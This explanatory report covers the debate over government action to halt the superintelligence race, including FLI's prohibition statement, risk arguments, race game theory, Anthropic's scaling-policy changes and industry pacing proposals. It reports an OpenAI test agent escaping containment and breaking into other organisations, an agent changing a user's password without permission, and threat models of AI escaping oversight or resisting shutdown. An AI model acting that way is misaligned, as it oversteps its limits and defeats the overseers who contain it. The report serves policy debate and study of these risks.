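# Government action to halt the superintelligence race, and the case for stigmatising the pursuit of superintelligence

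## What is being proposed, and by whom?

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has campaigned since 2014 on the dangers of powerful technologies, released an open letter on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. That day Max Tegmark of FLI, an AI researcher and professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Associated Press that he had written to the heads of all the major American AI developers but had not expected them to sign. He said he felt for them because they were stuck in a "race to the bottom", each afraid that a rival would overtake it. This was why he thought it so important to stigmatise the race, "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in" (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*).

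Tegmark makes two proposals in that sentence. The first is that a government should halt the race, since the companies running it won't. The second is to get a government to do so by first making the pursuit of superintelligence disreputable. Some people support the first and never mention the second, and the two need separate evidence.

### Superintelligence and the race to build it

In this report, superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The wording is close to that of the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 open letter, *Statement on Superintelligence*. Superintelligence is more capable than artificial general intelligence, which Tegmark described in *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, a July 2026 Democracy Now! broadcast, as AI that can do everything as well as a well-educated human.

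Other campaigners draw the line elsewhere. Malo Bourgon, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has warned for years of extinction from AI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he knew of no one standard definition. His own was an AI better at every cognitive task than any human, and probably than all humans combined. Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety firm Conjecture, gave a committee of the Canadian House of Commons (2025) a definition with an extra clause, that such an AI could also act beyond human oversight and control. And ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* drops the comparison with humans altogether, in favour of systems that can autonomously compromise national security and escape oversight. (ControlAI is a nonprofit that lobbies for a ban in several countries. Leahy now directs its American work.)

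If the definition of superintelligence includes escaping control, then "superintelligence is dangerous" is close to true by definition, and the only open question is whether anyone is about to build one. Under FLI's wording, a superintelligence could in principle be obedient, so the danger has to be argued for.

The race is the competition to build superintelligence first. O'Brien named Google, OpenAI and Meta among the competitors. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has described the company as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, quoted this against him in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving". States are competing too. When asked in July 2026 about tighter controls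 on AI firms, President Trump replied that whoever wins with AI "is going to win".

### Prohibition, pause and pacing

People who want the race to end or slow down ask for different things, and they use words like "pause" and "ban" loosely. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a member of Britain's upper house, described the October 2025 letter as a demand that work "should be paused". Transformer described the same letter as a call for a ban in its headline, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

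The mildest request is pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026 more than 1,100 scientists and senior AI company staff asked the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced systems. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar case in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* summarised. Altman and Elon Musk quickly co-signed, according to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), and the White House pushed back.

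A pause is a temporary stop to the development of any model more capable than existing ones. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for one in March 2023, in a letter that gathered 31,810 signatures, according to the institute's *FLI Open Letters*. None of the major companies heeded it. Elon Musk, the most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

A prohibition is a legal ban on developing superintelligence, either permanent or until stated conditions are met. It can last much longer than a pause while covering far fewer systems, because it applies only to superintelligence. A person can support both, as Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, did in November 2026 when she asked for a pause on advanced AI development and, separately, a ban on superintelligence.

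Advocates of prohibition tend to think pacing does not go far enough. When world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race in September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the talk of pacing on FLI's behalf and added that the situation was urgent and required practical solutions. A day earlier, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

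### The Statement on Superintelligence

The 2025 letter is the closest thing the movement has to a founding text. Its 30-word statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and the public firmly supports it. A short preamble lists the fears behind the proposal, which range from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to human extinction. The letter does not specify a law to impose the prohibition or a body to judge whether the conditions for lifting it have been met.

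The list of signatories drew attention. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, signed alongside Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two of the best-known voices on the American right. Other signatories included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Prince Harry and his wife Meghan; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the former Irish president Mary Robinson; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. O'Brien wrote that the organisers courted Bannon and Beck to reach Trump's movement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* judged the signatories the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. The Center is itself a campaigning organisation, but the list supports that judgement.

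The most recent tally on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website is 134,015 names. It is hard to tell from the count how strongly any signatory feels, or about what. The reasons given in FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), vary. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called smarter-than-human machines immoral as well as dangerous. Bengio wrote about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests he expects it to be reached. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI products already in use, which he said groom children and earn fortunes from adverts.

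The heads of the leading American companies did not sign the 2025 text, though some had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The head of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, did sign, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast debate between Tegmark and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser. The Trump administration was unmoved, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed "existential risk" from AI, according to Transformer, whose publisher takes donations from FLI.

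Interpretations differ on how strict a ban the statement calls for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a signatory, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, read it as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence. In the podcast debate, Dean Ball argued that a law would have to define superintelligence and that any definition would cover systems people want. In practice, he said, legislators would end up banning whichever model came two versions after the current one. Tegmark, who organised the statement, answered that the law need not define superintelligence. Companies would have to satisfy independent experts that a system's harms were acceptably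 small, as drug makers do, and a system nobody could control would fail. Ball replied that this was a licensing regime, and Tegmark agreed. By Tegmark's account, then, the best-known call for prohibition amounts to requiring a licence that nobody can currently obtain.

In March 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* repeated the letter's two conditions almost word for word, as the text in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* shows. The declaration also has a clause against designs that can replicate or improve themselves or resist shutdown. Its website (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders among its backers.

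### The argument in five premises

Tegmark has not laid his case out in steps. His remark takes a good deal for granted, and written in full it needs five premises:

1. Building superintelligence soon risks catastrophe.
2. The companies cannot stop by themselves.
3. A state can stop them.
4. States will not act until the pursuit of superintelligence is discredited.
5. Stigma can discredit it without doing more harm than good.

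Someone can argue for a ban using only the first three, as Hunt does. He argues that each company speeds ahead because the others do, that governments must therefore step in, and that they have managed difficult agreements before. Miotti goes further and asks why governments haven't acted, and he blames ignorance. AI executives have told policymakers only about profits, he writes, and policymakers have not grasped that superintelligence threatens national security. That diagnosis calls for briefings, with little role for shame. Leahy is closer to Tegmark. He told the Canadian committee, in remarks also on record at openparliament.ca, that bringing the risks into public debate was a first step towards "stigmatizing and potentially outlawing" the work.

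### Does superintelligence risk catastrophe?

Miotti and Leahy both begin by explaining that engineers train large AI models rather than writing them line by line. Engineers feed enormous amounts of data through a neural network, in effect billions of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts the numbers until the output is good. The result works, but its makers can't read it. Both cite Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside, which Leahy thinks is too high. Miotti concludes that no technical method in sight would keep humans in control of something vastly smarter. He adds that even if one laboratory found such a method, nothing would oblige its rivals to use it.

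The argument then moves from AI being opaque to AI being dangerous. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), Tegmark uses the analogy of a zoo, where the tigers are in cages because humans are cleverer. The analogy is weaker than it sounds, since tigers had no influence over how humans turned out and engineers have some over AI, though the argument from opacity is meant to answer this objection. Leahy was more specific before the Senate of Canada (2026). He expects millions of AI systems, rather than one rogue machine, to be set to many different tasks and to compete with one another for resources and political power until humans no longer decide anything. He pointed out that an AI as persuasive as a trained intelligence agent could be copied a million times.

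Another concern is speed. Once AI can do AI research better than people can, each model could build its successor, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Leahy told the House committee that by the time a system can do that, "it might already be too late". He told the senators that experts widely expect superintelligence within two to five years and that few think it is more than ten years away.

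Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, wrote in September 2026 that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* argues that enlarging language models will not be nearly enough, and treats recursive self-improvement as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s to avoid technical detail. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the concept itself. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extended upwards from mice to people to machines. In his view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

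Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes that objection and answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the word means in theory. The models that translate best also tend to forecast and write best. Alexander grants that progress will level off somewhere, but argues that nobody has given a good reason why it should do so just below human ability. He also reviews the doubts Pinker has raised about improvement since 2019 and finds that later models kept overtaking them. In November, Pinker (2026) attacked the doom scenario in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, along with Alexander's estimate that the chance of extinction is between one in five and one in three.

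In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result weakens the case of those who doubted that AI would progress quickly, but it does not show whether more capable AI would be dangerous. Dean Ball had told Tegmark a year earlier that by about 2030 he expected an AI that had largely solved mathematics and was speeding up AI research, without causing a catastrophe. He thinks such a catastrophe is possible but very unlikely, partly because he doubts that any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow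 the government.

The two camps also read the same accident differently. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an experimental agent, an AI that pursues a goal over many steps, had broken out of a test. Tegmark says it worked on its task for four and a half days, hacked its way onto the open internet and then got into four other organisations, among them the AI company Hugging Face. He called it a "canary in the coal mine". Newport calls it negligence, saying OpenAI removed the restrictions from a common technology and contained it badly. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, also attributes the year's incidents mainly to engineering failures, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The incident fits both readings because it is good evidence that an AI will take routes its makers never intended, but poor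 evidence on whether better containment would hold a much more capable one.

Numerical estimates of the risk don't settle the question either. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and Hinton called that "not unreasonable", as the science writer Philip Ball recounts in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Dean Ball, asked for his figure in the debate, said 0.01 per cent, and later admitted that he had made it up on the spot. The two figures differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and neither man has a method that the other would accept. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* makes this complaint about all such estimates. Philip Ball objects to talk of extinction itself, which he thinks is the industry's story about its own genius and draws attention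 away from harms already under way, such as lost jobs and the power of the companies.

If the sceptics are right, some parts of the argument weaken more than others. It would still be true that the companies cannot stop by themselves and that a state could stop them, but nobody would have much reason to care. A government that ignores an imaginary danger is behaving sensibly, so there would be no inaction to overcome. The claim that stigma does more good than harm would weaken most, because stigma does harm whether or not the danger is real, and only helping to avert a catastrophe can outweigh that harm. The size of the risk matters as much as its existence. Dean Ball's estimate of a hundredth of a per cent, taken literally, still implies some 800,000 expected deaths in a world of eight billion, and a ban that delayed medicines could plausibly cause as many deaths. It could not plausibly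 cause the 800 million that Hubinger's 10 per cent implies.

Newport shows that parts of the case hold even if superintelligence is not a danger. He thinks the belief in superintelligence makes companies reckless now, and he wants someone to intervene because he doesn't expect them to reform. That supports rules on testing and containment much better than it supports a prohibition. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, disputes only the timing. He thinks the insiders exaggerate what AI will do soon, but he finds their account of recklessness inside the laboratories plausible. If he is right, governments have longer to act than Tegmark and Miotti suppose.

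## Why would a company that fears superintelligence keep building it?

In October 2026 Anthropic registered to sell its shares to the public and told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that the company was asking investors "to fund a race" while conceding that capability might advance faster than safety.

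In a manifesto of August 2026, quoted by Platformer, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said he did not understand why anyone who thought AI would wipe out most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future". The usual answer is that a company that stops gives up its place while its rivals carry on, and the danger remains. This is the second of the five premises, that the companies cannot stop by themselves.

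### Four invented firms

The premise describes a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each gains by going ahead. An example with invented numbers shows how it works.

In a simple model, four firms are racing to build superintelligence, and the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If one firm quits, the other three carry on and hire its engineers, so the chance falls only to 9 per cent. If all four quit, it falls to zero. Staying in the race is worth V to each firm, counting profit, influence and whatever else it cares about. In a catastrophe, each firm would lose L.

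If all four stop together, each gives up V and avoids a 10 per cent chance of losing L, which is an expected loss of 0.10 × L. All four are therefore better off stopping together if L is greater than 10V.

If one firm stops alone, it gives up the same V but lowers the risk by only one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 × L. Stopping is in its interest only if L exceeds 100V.

If L lies between 10V and 100V, stopping benefits a firm only if the others stop too. Say V is $50 billion and L is $2 trillion, or 40V. If all four firms stopped, each would give up $50 billion to avoid an expected loss of $200 billion. A firm that stopped alone would give up $50 billion to avoid an expected loss of only $20 billion. So all four keep building, although each would be better off if they all stopped. This can happen even if every firm reasons correctly and is sincere about its fears.

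The benefit of quitting depends heavily on which firm quits. If the other firms were mostly copying the leader's methods, the leader's exit might cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5. That would reduce the expected loss by 0.05 × L, so quitting would be worthwhile once L exceeds 20V. If L is 40V, the leader should quit even though none of the other three should.

The example also depends on what a firm counts in L. If it counts only money, it can't lose more than everything it owns, so L can't be many times V. Such a firm wouldn't want to stop even if the other three did, because it would be giving up V for certain to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing about the same amount. If its managers count other people's lives, L becomes enormous, because lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. Managers who believed that, and cared, would stop even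 if no other firm did.

So the simple version of the trap applies to people who fear for themselves and their company but give the rest of humanity little weight. Few AI executives would describe themselves that way. Those who say they fear for everyone usually dispute the 9 per cent. They think their own firm is more careful than its rivals, so its exit would leave the risk unchanged or raise it, say to 11 per cent. In that case no value of L would make the firm quit, and the more its managers feared a catastrophe, the more determined they would be to stay. A joint halt would still be the best result for everyone. But every firm can believe it is more careful than its rivals, and the four firms can't all be more careful than their average.

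### *Racing to the Precipice*

The example takes the 10 per cent risk as given. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a model in which the race itself creates the risk. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released the paper as a technical report, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

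A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. When µ is small, a mediocre team can beat a brilliant one by dropping its precautions.

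The authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. The easiest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then pick the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, instead of watching a rival win, is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ.
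- It would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε. That costs it ε/n.

The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ ≥ en.

With µ = 1, four teams and full enmity, each team takes only a quarter of the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. With two teams it is 50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

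| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |

Going from two teams to four raises the chance of disaster in every column, at either level of enmity. There is an exception at higher values of µ when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

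Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. When every team knows all the others' capabilities, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead over the second team allows, so a close race is dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* therefore sees some merit in keeping capabilities secret when enmity is high, but adds that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

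None of the percentages is a forecast. Nobody has measured µ or e for real companies, and the teams in the model can neither quit nor make a deal. The model is useful for showing how much depends on enmity, since much of the danger comes from teams that mind losing nearly as much as they mind disaster. Someone who thought a disaster would kill everyone, and that a rival's success would only cost money, would have an e close to zero. In the no-knowledge case with µ = 1, four teams take every precaution as long as e is a quarter or less.

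Some people who fear superintelligence have reasons other than vanity for wanting to build it before a rival does. Platformer noted that Amodei described two kinds of nightmare in a January 2026 essay, one in which humans lose control of AI and another in which an autocrat seizes control of it. Anyone who takes both seriously will see a win by the wrong rival as close to a disaster.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to stop alone

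Anthropic once made a public promise that ran against all these incentives. Researchers who had left OpenAI over safety founded the company in 2021, and in September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

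On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew that promise. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarised a report in TIME. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company blamed "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. This is the version of the four-firm example in which quitting raises the risk. The company conceded that the situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

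In a post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons. First, its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Second, the US government had moved slowly and had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. It added that it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safety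 levels loosely, but had decided that this would defeat their purpose.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Futurism, which reprinted his remarks, suggested that Anthropic might be becoming more like its rivals and that its leaders had come to see the pledge as a hindrance.

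Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in what it calls highly capable models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The delay would last until it could make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and its own fall short. The first commitment fits the arithmetic above, in which the leader has the most reason to stop. But neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival. In that case, Anthropic promises to publish risk reports every three to six months, and to get explicit approval from its board and an oversight trust whenever it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are dangerous too.

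The gap matters because a promise to pause is only worth something when pausing is a sacrifice, and the sacrifice is greatest when rivals are close behind. Anthropic's best defence is that it would be giving up its influence for nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* offers some evidence against that. In its model, with full enmity and µ = 1, removing one of four teams lowers the chance of disaster from 75 to 67 per cent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, or from 80 to 75 per cent if every team knows them all. But the teams in the model all have the same attitude to risk, so it doesn't show what would happen if an unusually careful one left.

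Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic is unusually careful. The company said that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The same figure for its rivals would make this one easier to interpret.

Anthropic had reached version 3.3 of the policy by the end of May, and it told investors the same thing in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow its development on its own. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would do the rest only if the whole industry did. He also found that its core business plan was recursive self-improvement, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. Many critics consider recursive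 self-improvement the most dangerous part of pursuing superintelligence.

### What a company would give up

We can also use the prospectus to estimate V roughly. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, up from $965 billion in its last private funding round, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Reuters reported that it might raise as much as $100 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. At $2 trillion, buyers would be paying almost thirty times annual revenue at that rate, which makes sense only if they expect much better models and far more customers. Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers with no long-term contract. If Anthropic announced that it would build nothing more capable, it would lose most of that valuation, and the two customers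 could leave.

Anthropic has also made commitments that are hard to meet without growth. It agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX under a deal that runs into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The SpaceX deal comes to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. SpaceX owns xAI, so Anthropic is paying a competitor for computing capacity. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's income depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported the company's warning that slower growth could leave it short of cash and at risk of default.

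Pressure from investors only partly explains why Anthropic keeps racing. Mowshowitz points out that the founders hold a special share that will let them largely run the company indefinitely. He also calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is less serious than it looks, because about $72 billion of it reflects the rising value of notes that investors can exchange for shares. So Anthropic could afford to slow down for a while, and no outside shareholder could stop it. Most of the pressure comes from contracts that its managers chose to sign, and they would presumably have signed smaller ones if they had expected to pause.

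High pay for researchers also discourages a company from stopping. When Zuckerberg rebuilt Meta's AI division in 2025, his lieutenants offered researchers from OpenAI and Google packages worth nine figures, according to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. A laboratory that stopped would soon lose its best people, and their knowledge, to firms that were still racing, which is one reason to think a single exit would cut the risk by so little. Some researchers leave the industry despite the pay, as Jacob Coxon of Anthropic did in September 2026 because he feared that the companies were racing to build systems they could not control.

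OpenAI has put off a very large payday by delaying its share listing. It filed confidentially in June 2026, but Altman said in September, citing safety, that the company would not go public that year.

### "If you're building Frankenstein, stop"

In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down under government rules. The US vice-president, J.D. Vance, responded on the All-In Podcast, in remarks reported by NDTV, by asking why people at the frontier of AI were throwing up their hands and demanding global governance. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, adding that if it was too late for that, they should build defences against it. He complained that companies wanting to defend themselves against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models could not get access to the tools. He did not accuse Amodei of seeking rules that would shut out competitors, and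 said everyone he knew had told him that Amodei was earnest.

Vance has a point about the word "cannot", since nothing physically prevents Anthropic from stopping. A manager who really puts the chance of human extinction above 10 per cent, as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger does, has an L so large that even a one-point cut in that chance would justify stopping. But Vance's advice is weak because it deals with one firm at a time. If one firm in the four-firm example followed it, the world would still face a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe, and Vance offered only better defences against that.

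Zuckerberg is more optimistic about companies' incentives. On 15 September he wrote that every laboratory had "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace, and the ability to act on its own, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. He said Meta had held back Muse, an AI agent that operates apps on a user's behalf, for several months of safety work. Digi24 reported his remark that Meta had not asked everyone else to do the same first. He said other firms would also act because customers will drop an AI that doesn't do what they want, and because companies face heavy liability for the harm their models do.

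In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that Facebook and Instagram had harmed children. Liability on that scale gives a company a strong motive to fix a product that leaks addresses or loses people's money. It works less well for catastrophes, because a court can take no more than a company owns, however much harm the company causes, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. Meta's settlement also came years after the harm.

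By April 2026, according to The Indian Express, Meta had a version of Muse it could have released, but it spent months making it safer. In August a 14-person start-up called Instinct had a hit with a similar agent. Three people with knowledge of the meeting said that Zuckerberg then told two senior executives that Muse was ready despite the risks. Both executives knew that in a recent test it had changed a user's password without permission. Meta released Muse on 8 September. A spokesperson denied that Instinct had anything to do with the release and pointed again to the delay.

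The two accounts are compatible. Meta delayed the product without being asked and, if the insiders are right, stopped delaying when a competitor appeared. Little has gone wrong since, apart from some breaches of privacy, so the risk may have been reasonable. But delaying a consumer product is weak evidence of whether Meta would stop training more capable models, which is the issue in the argument over superintelligence.

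Altman objected to the logic of the race. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference on 15 September, he criticised companies for "saying things like we will only slow down if" (Financial Express, *‘Trust us’: Billionaire Sam Altman hits back at AI debate ‘framing’*). He said the public wanted safety whatever rivals did, and "there should be no qualifier on that" (Financial Express, *AI safety debate takes centre stage at Dreamforce*). He named nobody, but the description fits Anthropic's February policy well. A day earlier he had written that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (Raj, 2026, *Sam Altman urges caution on AI*). He added that OpenAI now writes an explicit argument for safety before any training run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

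Altman's own record is mixed. Days before Dreamforce, he told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, with the qualifier "alongside other leading labs", according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed on 16 September that none of the executives calling for restraint had named a model that would be delayed as a result.

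OpenAI has, however, slowed down twice without waiting for a law. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused training for two weeks. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) described pauses of this kind as a way to strengthen safeguards when models reach new levels of capability. At the end of September OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety tests. So a company can slow down alone when it has a specific fault to fix. It loses only a small part of V by delaying for a few weeks, and can then resume. Altman has not offered to leave the race. He said that progress had been rapid and would continue to be, but that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be".

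## Could the companies agree to stop without a law?

In the four-firm example, every firm is better off if all four stop, so the obvious remedy is a deal to stop. Anthropic offered something close to one in June 2026, when the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement in which the company expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Nicholas Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, took the offer seriously in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) and warned that antitrust law might forbid it.

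The law is only one obstacle. The firms would also need a way to check on one another, every serious competitor would have to join, and breaking the deal would have to leave a firm worse off than keeping it. The companies moved slowly towards an agreement in the second half of 2026, and how far they got is good evidence of which condition is hardest to meet.

### From the staff letter to the White House accord

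On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and that the world had no tools for slowing it together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

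Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Dean Ball, who had argued against Tegmark's prohibition in their 2025 debate and now works at OpenAI, also endorsed it. He wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, against 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and its laboratory DeepMind, according to a rough count reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Mowshowitz also noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories, 267 people, withheld their names, according to akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a saved copy of the list.

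Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 per cent, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it at once. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and necessary to get so many signatures.

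Amodei went further on 12 September in "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued for acting now because AI had begun to help build its own successors, and because the July break-in at Hugging Face showed what misaligned agents, those pursuing goals their makers did not intend, could already do. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the danger. Laws take time, so he wanted companies to start voluntarily while legislators worked, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

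His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much as an employee would have.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, from a ban on AI-made biological weapons up to a full pause.

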